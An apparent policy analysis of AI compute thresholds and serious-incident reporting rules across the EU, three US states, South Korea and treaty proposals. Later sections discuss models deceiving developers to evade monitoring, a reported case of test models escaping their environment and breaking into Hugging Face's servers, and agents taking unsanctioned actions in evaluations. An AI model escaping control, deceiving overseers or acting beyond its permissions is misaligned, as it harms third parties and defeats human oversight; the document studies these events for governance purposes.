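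| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As California | As California | As California | As California; upper tier also registers with the state and shares its costs |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | As California | As California | As California | As California, with the framework from 2028; upper tier also registers, and hires an independent auditor every year from 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act (in force) | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus the two other conditions | None for safety duties | Cumulative training compute | Manage risks throughout the model's life, set up an incident response system, report to the ministry |
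| China, TC260 framework (guidance) | Reportedly near 10²⁶ FLOP | None reported | Not reported | No statutory duties reported |

Published accounts of the Korean law disagree on the unit of its 10²⁶ threshold. Cooley correctly gives it as a total number of operations. Eichen and the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* give it as operations *per second*, probably because the plural "FLOPs" looks like "FLOPS", the abbreviation for a speed. Taken literally, a per-second threshold would exempt everyone, because reaching it would require 100 billion chips running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

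### Figures proposed for a treaty

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify a compute threshold. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10²⁵, and Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre above 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues would also start monitoring at 10²² FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would require a licence from 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues would also cap the speed of computing clusters at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and Aguirre would cap it at 10²⁰.

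These figures do not match the thresholds in existing laws. Scher and colleagues would ban a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below every threshold in the table except the EU's rough test for a general-purpose model. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the American laws do not cover. California could not implement either treaty with its current statute, because the statute does not identify the developers whose models the treaty would prohibit.

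The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, has suggested a threshold closer to those in current law. GCSP describes the proposal as a reference band of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, combined with evidence that a model's capabilities go well beyond the previous state of the art. The American and Korean thresholds are at the bottom of this band, at 10²⁶, and the EU's is below it, at 10²⁵. A band also lets each government choose its own threshold. If one party chose 10²⁶ and another 10²⁷, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be subject only to the first party's rules, though both had followed the agreement.

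### Two ways to estimate the total

In an annex to its guidelines, the Commission describes two ways to estimate training compute. A provider can use either, or any other method it believes to be accurate within 30%.

The architecture-based method estimates compute from the model's design. For many large language models, the Commission accepts the usual formula of six operations per parameter for every training token. In one of its examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens uses 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. In another, a model with only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens uses 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so only the smaller model passes the test for general-purpose models. The formula is for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If such a model used a fifth of them, entering the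 full number in the formula would overstate the total fivefold.

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve on average. Suppose a developer runs 4,096 chips for 60 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about that of Nvidia's H100. Sixty days is 5.184 million seconds, so at peak speed the chips would perform 4,096 × 5.184 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 2.12 × 10²⁵ operations. The total reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ at about 47% utilisation. At 40% it is 8.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. At 50% it is 1.06 × 10²⁵, and the developer must notify the Commission.

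The Commission's 30% margin is wide enough for a provider to report 8.5 × 10²⁴ when the true figure is 1.06 × 10²⁵, an error of 25% of the estimate. With that margin, any estimate above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ could mean a true total over the threshold. Providers must document their assumptions and keep monitoring the total, but the guidelines contain no rule for an estimate whose margin extends across 10²⁵. Some margin is unavoidable because providers have to make their estimate before training begins, but it means that two honest providers with identical training runs could fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

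The two methods can also give different totals for the same run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. Doing this for the whole model adds about two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, so the chips perform about a third more operations. The Commission lets providers exclude this repeated work. The architecture formula excludes it automatically, but a hardware estimate includes it if the utilisation figure covers everything the chips did. If the formula gives 9 × 10²⁴ operations for a run, the hardware estimate could therefore be 1.2 × 10²⁵. The American laws contain no such exclusion, so a developer near 10²⁶ has to guess whether to count the repeated operations.

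Regulators mostly have to rely on the compute figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical means of checking them. A treaty with a low threshold would make checking harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-class chips if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. A thousand such chips at 40% utilisation perform 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, so a developer could use them to break Scher and colleagues' proposed ban in a building whose cooling equipment looks like a supermarket's. The same chips would take about 80 years to reach 10²⁷ operations.

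### What goes into the total

The real laws are more consistent on fine-tuning than those of the imaginary states A and B. The EU and the three American states all count it, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the model's parameters according to how well it did. They differ more in how they treat other work around the main training run.

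The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) gave similar advice in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. They recommended counting by default everything that directly updates the released model's parameters, and allowing exclusions only under clear criteria. They acknowledged that they had little evidence, since among companies with models specialised in reasoning, only the Chinese developer DeepSeek had published details of its training methods and compute. They also wrote that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

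Whether a model is over the threshold can depend on the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model generates. The Commission requires providers to count this compute if the data are private, including the compute for data they discard. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

The model with 100 billion parameters described above took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Suppose its developer also used a model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens, some of them for the training data. Generating a token takes only two operations per parameter, because the parameters are not being updated, so this took 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold, even if the developer kept only a tenth of the generated tokens.

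The same developer could get back under the threshold by publishing the data, because the Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. Its reason is that such data may be indistinguishable from other public material. That makes sense for a developer who collects text from the internet, but not for the one who generated the data and knows exactly how much compute it took. As worded, however, the guidelines let both exclude that compute.

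Providers can also leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments, and auxiliary models such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The exclusion for distillation probably matters most. A developer can train a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then use its outputs to train a small one. The small model's total includes the compute used to generate those outputs, if they are private, but not the compute used to train the large model. New York's original law would have covered some of these small models under its $5 million test.

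The American statutes have much shorter counting rules. They include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", but none of them mentions synthetic data, reward models or distillation. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate data has to decide whether the second figure belongs to the "original training run". If it does, the developer is over 10²⁶ in all three states. New York's act lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules to implement the law, and that office could settle the question. Its answer would not bind California or Illinois, so three statutes with the same words could end up with different counting rules.

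The unit also differs slightly. The EU and South Korea set their thresholds in floating-point operations, while the American laws also include whole-number operations. The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. South Korea's threshold starts at exactly 10²⁶ instead of just above it, which will hardly ever matter.

### When another company modifies the model

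The EU treats a model as the same model through any changes its provider makes after the main training run begins. The model's training compute total therefore grows as the provider updates it, and a model that was below 10²⁵ FLOP at release can cross the threshold a year later.

If a different company modifies the model, the compute it uses is counted separately. The Commission will normally treat that company as the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the compute used for the original. If the original posed systemic risk, the modified version does too, and the second company takes on all the duties for it. The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It accepts that few modifications are currently this large.

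If the original model was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of that is 6.7 × 10²⁵, so a company that modified it with 5 × 10²⁵ would not become a provider. If the company doesn't know the original's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses the 10²⁵ threshold instead, a third of which is 3.3 × 10²⁴. The same modification is then fifteen times the limit, and the company has all the duties of a provider only because the original developer didn't disclose how much compute it used.

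California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, used a fixed figure instead. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced another covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That would have included the company in the example. The law California did pass defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. This most naturally means that a company counts only its own operations, so the example company's 5 × 10²⁵ is not enough. New York's law has the same wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the New York law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models.

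Illinois may differ, because the engrossed text of its bill, which predates the governor's signature, omits the phrase about what the person has used. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original training run. Read literally, this could include a company that only briefly fine-tuned someone else's frontier model. Legislators probably did not intend that, since Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the act as modelled in large part on the other two, but a court would still have to explain the omission.

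South Korea also uses a threshold of one third, but apparently of a model's parameters rather than its training compute. Eichen lists "retaining" at least a third of the parameters among the changes that can make a second company responsible for a model. This is presumably a slip for "retraining", because nearly every modification retains most of the original. Fine-tuning often adjusts all of a model's parameters while using about 1% of the original compute. A company that fine-tuned a model this way would be far below the EU's threshold of a third of the original compute, but far above South Korea's threshold. Eichen's list also includes changes that need no training compute, such as deploying the system in a new setting that expands its use.

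### One developer under every law

Suppose a company that had revenue of $300 million last year has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, by any counting method, and offers it in all five jurisdictions.

The company's model is twenty times over the EU compute threshold, which applies regardless of revenue. The company should have notified the Commission before the main training run began, since it could already estimate the total compute. All the other EU duties in the table also apply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of this company's revenue is $9 million, so its maximum fine is €15 million.

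In California the company is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a short report when it releases the model, covering, for example, intended uses and supported languages, and must report serious incidents to the state. It may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who raise certain safety concerns. It does not have to write a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments or tell the state about risks from using the model internally. The statute's civil penalties of up to $1 million apply only to large frontier developers, so the company faces no such penalty if it fails to report an incident.

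From 1 January 2027, its position in New York will be almost the same. It will again not face the civil penalties, and it will not have to register. In Illinois it will also be in the lower tier, exempt from the audits that start in 2028.

New York's original test would probably have given a different result. At 40% utilisation, chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s need about 139 million chip-hours to perform 2 × 10²⁶ operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run would cost $278 million, well over the $100 million at which New York would have treated the developer as large. A start-up funded by investors can spend that much while earning little. The amendment brought New York into line with California and moved companies like this one into the lower tier.

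The company's model meets South Korea's compute condition, but it must also be state of the art and potentially have widespread and significant effects. If competitors have since trained much larger models, the company may be able to argue that the law does not apply. Otherwise it must manage risks throughout the model's life and report serious incidents to the ministry. Revenue matters here only for a foreign company without a Korean address, which must appoint a local representative if it has total revenue above 1 trillion won, AI service revenue above 10 billion won or a million daily users in Korea. The AI service threshold is about $7 million at 1,400 won to the dollar, so this company almost certainly needs a representative. Fines go up to 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose any in the first year.

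GCSP's account of China does not suggest any binding duty. The treaty proposals would be much stricter than any of the laws. Those from Scher and Al Ramiah and their colleagues would have banned the training run, and those from Miotti and Aguirre would have required a licence for it.

The four laws that share the figure of 10²⁶ give this company three light sets of duties and one that may be heavy or may not apply. The revenue test explains most of the difference within the United States. If the company's revenue rose to $501 million, it would move to the upper tier in all three states the next year, even if its model didn't change. There is a reasonable case for sparing small firms the cost of frameworks and audits, but revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. The California Legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future.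 A revenue test in a treaty would also require parties to agree on an exchange rate, or the same company could count as large in one country and small in another.

### Compute spent when a model is used

All of these thresholds count only the compute used to train a model, not the compute used each time someone runs it (inference). This omission matters more than it used to, because a model can now do better on a hard problem by reasoning through more steps, or by making many attempts and picking the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari argues that a capability requiring 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute during inference. These figures are illustrative, but the second model would fall below every threshold for extra duties in the table. Erben and colleagues also found that the link between training compute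 and capability had weakened, partly for this reason.

Adding inference compute to the total would not work. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. Ten billion answers of 5,000 tokens each therefore take 10²⁵ operations, so a popular model would cross the EU's threshold by answering ordinary questions. A thousand attempts at one dangerous problem, at 10,000 tokens each, would use only 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Compute per task is the relevant quantity, and users can change it with every request. A law on inference would need a separate metric and its own counting rule.

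Some inference already counts as training compute. When a developer uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason, the model generates many attempts before its parameters change. The American laws count reinforcement learning compute, and the Commission's general rule also covers these attempts. Training a model to reason for longer therefore adds to the total, but a customer's use of the trained model does not, however long it runs.

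The laws also differ in what regulators can do about a capable model below the threshold. The Commission can designate one as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. California only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models. South Korea's conditions on capability and impact can only exempt models above the threshold, because a model must meet them as well as the compute threshold to be covered. The objection is therefore much stronger against the laws that use 10²⁶ than against the EU's.

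Ansari would keep training thresholds and, like Heim and Koessler, considers them useful as a first screen. Erben and colleagues would aim them at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That seems right for now, because the companies that can afford the largest training runs also tend to have the most chips for inference. A training threshold will therefore identify most of the developers a regulator wants to hear from, but it will miss a smaller model that another company runs with a lot of inference compute.

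States could add rules on inference for such cases, but would struggle to check each other's compliance. Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for monitoring and controlling inference and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial service. None was adequate against a well-resourced state that ran the models itself and wanted to evade the rules. Training compute is also hard to verify, but a run of 10²⁶ operations occupies a large data centre for weeks or months, so other governments have some chance of detecting it.

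## Common definitions and the reporting of AI incidents

A compute threshold determines which developers a law covers. Most of the laws also require those developers to report serious incidents to a government, and that duty depends on describing an event rather than measuring a quantity. Regulators who disagree about the size of a training run can compare their calculations, but if they disagree about whether an incident was serious, they can rely only on the law's wording. A reporting system that spans several countries therefore seems to need a common definition of a serious incident.

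### Shared meanings, shared words and shared forms

A *common definition* is one set by the agreement itself rather than by each party's law. The International Health Regulations of 2005, a treaty under which states report outbreaks and similar events to the World Health Organization (WHO), contain several. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains that Article 1 defines "disease" as an illness or medical condition, whatever its origin, that threatens or could threaten human health. A party whose own statutes define disease more narrowly must still use the treaty's definition when it reports.

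States can also use the same term with different meanings. If a treaty requires reports of "serious incidents" but lets each legislature decide what is serious, the national totals will cover different things under the same heading. A shared form standardises what a report contains, such as the date, the model and the harm, but governments using it may still report different events.

California, New York and Illinois have come close to a common definition by copying wording. Their laws describe the event a developer must report in almost identical words, but no agreement between the states fixes what those words mean. The same is true of their rules for counting compute.

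### What a developer must report

California's SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
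- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

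The amount of harm needed to trigger a report therefore varies widely. One bodily injury is enough if it follows from stolen weights or a loss of control. Property damage alone apparently has to exceed $1 billion. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of data without injuring anyone or deceiving the developer, the statute would not require a report.

New York and Illinois adopted the same four kinds of incident and the same definition of catastrophic risk as California. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. That version also covered certain events that only showed an increased risk of such harm, so New York came into line with California partly by narrowing what developers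 had to report.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act gives no figure for any of these results. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that these laws also do not define the word "incident".

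The EU and California each require reports of some incidents that the other does not. If a man takes a chatbot's medical advice and ends up in intensive care, that is probably a serious incident in the EU, where indirect harm to one person's health is enough. It isn't one in California, because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model. If a model in everyday use hides its actions from the developer's monitoring software, and the developer catches it before any harm follows, California may require a report, but the EU AI Act's definition does not cover it.

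The EU rules on timing come from two places. Article 55 of the Act, which applies to models with systemic risk, requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply, adds deadlines of two to fifteen days depending on the harm. It also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, with a deadline of five days. (Article 73 of the Act has its own schedule of deadlines, but for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices.)

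| Rule | Harm that triggers a report | Events without harm | Deadline | Start of the clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Any of the Act's four results | Some breaches of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay | Not stated | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | As the Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Near misses, if the provider judges them important enough | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | As the Act |
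| California SB 53 | One injury after weight theft or loss of control; otherwise more than 50 people or $1 billion | Deceiving the developer, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days | Discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As California | As California | 72 hours | Determination, or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
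| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | As California | As California | 72 hours | Reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That report goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police, which may not be the office in the table. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms that the signed Illinois act kept the 72-hour deadline and both recipients.

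When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose a developer's engineers notice something odd on 1 March, have enough facts on 4 March to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and finish their investigation on 20 March. The Illinois deadline is 7 March. Under the New York State Senate's text, the period starts from a determination "or" a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The sensible reading is whichever comes first, which also gives 7 March, though a developer could argue for 23 March. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so the deadline is 19 March if a reasonable belief counts as discovery, but 4 April, four weeks after the Illinois deadline, if only the finished investigation counts.

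The states ask for only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short, plain description, though their reporting systems also have a field for whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The EU expects more. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the third draft of the Code of Practice committed providers to describing the chain of events, analysing the root cause and including, as far as possible, the outputs that led to the incident. A foreign regulator reading a California report would learn that something had happened, but probably not enough to check whether other developers' models had the same fault.

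A foreign regulator might never see an incident report filed with a US state. California lets officials pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, and Illinois's list is much the same. Neither list includes other countries, so if a treaty required governments to exchange incident reports, the federal government would have to pass them on or the states would have to change their laws. New York's wording, "other governmental entities", may be broad enough to include foreign governments. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, the first due in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

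### A break-in with no injuries

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Gold, 2026, *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers*). OpenAI called it an unprecedented cyber incident. Nobody is known to have been physically injured.

California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but under the statute, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition of catastrophic risk also includes cyberattacks without human oversight, but the damage was far below the required $1 billion.

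That leaves deception, the only one of the four kinds that *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) considers usable before harm has occurred. Breaking out of a test environment subverts the developer's controls, but it isn't obviously a "deceptive technique against the frontier developer". The exemption for evaluations would probably not have helped OpenAI, because the company was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive it. An agency that read "deceptive" broadly could have decided the event was reportable. New York and Illinois will apply the same words from January 2027, and neither has to follow California's reading.

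The EU result depends on the text used. A break-in at a hosting company is probably not a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Act's other categories require serious harm or a breach of rights. The Code's wording on serious cybersecurity breaches fits much better, so a provider that follows the Code would have a strong reason to report within five days. It is less certain how these duties apply to a model the provider has not yet put on the EU market.

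*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Code also covers near misses. The provider that had the near miss decides for itself whether the event has materially undermined its case that the model's systemic risk is acceptable. If it has, the provider updates its safety framework or its report on the model, and the AI Office learns of the near miss from the update.

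Under the OECD's definitions, which many governments use as a starting point, the break-in was probably a serious hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident, rather than a serious incident itself. It was not reportable in California but was probably reportable under a voluntary European code. If every country had adopted California's definition word for word and read it as California did, their rules would have been consistent, but none would have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

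The case for requiring reports before harm occurs is that the developer often can't see the harm. If a model helps someone plan a biological attack, the developer may have a record of the conversation but not know what the user did next. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* proposes requiring a report before harm when three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result. The break-in partly meets the third condition. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, while OpenAI's security team had separately noticed unusual activity on its own systems.

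The objections to reporting events that could plausibly lead to harm are mostly about volume and judgement. Actual harm is comparatively easy to recognise, while almost any bug could plausibly lead to something worse. These events are also not rare. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people in ten evaluation runs. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition law on 16 November 2026, the filings mentioned at least 80 cyber incidents, most not previously public, according to Inc. Russia's *Новости* (2026). OpenAI rejected the claim that it systematically neglects safety.

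An agency could handle eighty reports, and if it had received them, it would have known about the pattern before it prepared a lawsuit. Some of the intrusions in the lawsuit also reportedly reached employees' personal data. In the EU, that could breach the rules that protect fundamental rights, and the provider might have to report it even though nobody was injured.

OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for events such as breaking into computer systems, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An expert quoted in the article thought this might also protect OpenAI's lead, since competitors may be less able to afford the monitoring. Monitoring would help developers notice more break-ins, but they would not have to report most of them unless the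 legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

### The OECD and Hiroshima forms

Two international templates for AI reporting already exist. One is the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in February 2025. Its 29 criteria cover the event, the type and severity of the harm, the people affected, the economic sector, and the data, model and task involved. Only a minority are mandatory, mainly the basic facts of the event. The rest are optional so that countries can fit the form to their own laws.

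The OECD framework accompanies the organisation's definitions of incidents and hazards, which are the closest the field has to a common definition. The definitions are not binding, and the framework leaves each government to decide who must report, how soon and to whom, and what happens if they don't. It also leaves readers to judge what counts as "serious". The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that this and similar databases contain only what people have made public or chosen to submit. One of them, the AI Incident Database, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Schwab and colleagues treat these figures as a sign of a rising trend, not a complete count. Some of the increase could reflect more press coverage.

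The Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, produced a code of conduct in 2023 for companies developing advanced AI. Since 2025, the OECD has operated the initiative's reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire about how a company follows the code. The questions cover risk assessment, security, transparency, organisational governance, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and wider public benefits. Companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have published answers.

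In answering the governance questions, companies describe how they handle incidents. They do not report individual events, so the answers show which companies have a procedure but not how often they have used it. The process covers "the most advanced AI systems", and Schwab and colleagues call it the first multilateral instrument to define its scope by capability. But it sets no threshold for "most advanced", so companies largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

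A treaty could adopt the OECD's form largely unchanged. Regulators could then compare the reports they received, and a developer could reuse most of one report for the next. The form would not have helped with the Hugging Face break-in, because the developer would first have needed a reason to fill it in.

### What twenty jurisdictions require

Schwab and colleagues examined how widely governments outside the United States and China have adopted reporting duties. They call their sample "AI middle powers", meaning economies that host no developer of the most capable models but have some influence over how people use them. The sample covers nineteen jurisdictions, including Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and Switzerland, plus the EU. Five researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills issued up to 30 July 2026. Where a completed search found no rule, they recorded a "confirmed absence"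 to distinguish it from a gap in the search.

The data on serious incident reporting include 27 provisions and 78 confirmed absences. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none at all, while France and Germany rely on EU law.

Schwab and colleagues argue that a reporting duty needs four parts: a body to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. Most of the 27 provisions lack at least one. Nineteen state no consequence. Only six set a deadline in hours or days, and the rest use words such as "promptly", leave the deadline to later rules or another regime, or don't mention timing. Only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian resolution that gives courts 72 hours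 to report problems with their own use of generative AI.

Model developers are mostly exempt from reporting duties. Nine provisions are addressed to providers, but only three of these are binding and in force, and all three are European. Elsewhere the duty falls on banks, online platforms or government departments. South Korea has a compute threshold and requires developers above it to manage safety incidents, but the researchers found that neither the AI Basic Act nor its decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. The ministry's draft notice may partly fill this gap. The reporting duty they did find in Korea is in voluntary guidance for financial companies. That guidance is unusually broad in one respect, because companies should report even a concern that an AI incident may spread into a wider crisis.

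Several countries route AI incidents through reporting systems they already had for cyberattacks, data breaches or financial crime. This is quick, and the regulator already has powers over the companies. But these systems still use their original definitions of a reportable incident, so an AI failure that exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not have to be reported, however dangerous it was. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority avoided part of this problem by telling financial firms to report suspicions arising from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. India's computer emergency response team similarly added AI-assisted hacking to the events that organisations must report within six hours.

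The mapping probably understates what governments do, because it excludes defence and national security and counts only duties triggered by harm as the OECD defines it. A rule that required reports only of near misses would not have qualified. The researchers looked separately for duties to report near misses and found no binding ones in the sample. They also found no body responsible for combining reports from different developers, so regulators might not notice if five companies' models failed in the same way.

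For a treaty, the lack of a reporting duty in some jurisdictions may matter more than the differences between existing duties. Half of these jurisdictions have no such duty, so a common definition would not conflict with one. But they also have no agency to receive reports and no penalty for failing to file them, and each one that joined the treaty would have to create both.

### One definition, 142 officials' answers

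The health regulations offer a rare chance to see what officials do with a definition they all share. States must tell WHO about any event that "may constitute a public health emergency of international concern". Annex 2 of the regulations turns this into four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
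4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A state must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. For a few diseases, it must report even a single case, whatever the answers. *Global Public Health Security* lists these as smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, new subtypes of human influenza, and SARS. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*, a state has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify WHO. The state decides only whether the event *may* be an emergency, and WHO's Director-General decides whether it is one.

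Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested how consistently officials apply the questions. They wrote ten short fictional scenarios, including arsenic in drinking water, a moderate rise in dengue fever and a case of wild polio. In late 2009 they sent these to the offices that 193 states had designated for contact with WHO, and 142 replied. For each scenario, the officials answered the four questions and then decided whether to notify. Seven international experts did the same exercise, and the researchers treated an answer as correct if at least five of the experts gave it.

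The median share of officials who gave the same answer on whether to notify was 78% across the ten scenarios. Agreement was fairly high in six scenarios, where 76% to 91% chose to notify. In the other four, agreement ranged from 54% to 60%, with a median of 55%.

Countries agree with each other less often than these percentages suggest. If 80% of countries would report an event and 20% would not, two countries chosen at random will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). At 55%, they will agree about half the time, or about as often as if each had decided by coin toss. Answers were not unanimous even for the polio case, although states must report wild polio without applying the questions.

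The officials erred towards reporting. A median of 82% of officials agreed with the experts on the five events that the experts considered notifiable, compared with 51% on the four that the experts would not have reported. Disagreement was greatest on questions that needed a forecast. Fewer than 60% of officials gave the same answer to one of the four questions in ten cases, five of which concerned the "significant risk of international spread". Officials readily agreed that heavy arsenic contamination was serious, but disagreed about how many extra dengue cases would be serious.

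Many officials also did not follow the rule for combining their own answers. 64% of them did so at least once, either by deciding not to notify after answering yes to two questions or by notifying without two yes answers. These errors affected 15% of all decisions, and the seven experts never made them. Agreement with the experts was higher among officials who used Annex 2 more often and among those from richer countries, but these two factors explained only 15% of the variation in officials' scores.

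The study has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. A one-paragraph description of a fictional outbreak is simpler than a real outbreak, and officials may have wanted to look cooperative in a survey for WHO, which paid for the research and employed two of the authors. Ministers can also be involved in real decisions. Most of these limits would make officials look more consistent or more willing to report than they are, so actual agreement may well be lower.

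A second study, *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, measured how well the four questions identify events of international concern. They picked up 95.6% of those events but correctly excluded only 38% of the others. As a result, only 35.5% of the events they flagged were of international concern. These figures imply that about 26 of every 100 events in the study were of international concern, and that the questions would have flagged 25 of those and 46 of the other 74. The study considered this acceptable as long as states send WHO few notifications. It recommended making the criteria for "serious" and "unusual" more specific if notifications increase, but not so specific that they miss unfamiliar threats.

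The AI laws use similar wording. Identifying a "materially increased catastrophic risk" requires a forecast, like the question about international spread, and will probably divide officials in the same way. "Bodily injury" can be observed more directly, like arsenic in the water. Legislators who want consistent decisions will be tempted to use only terms of this second kind, but such terms are largely why the Hugging Face break-in did not count as an incident in California.

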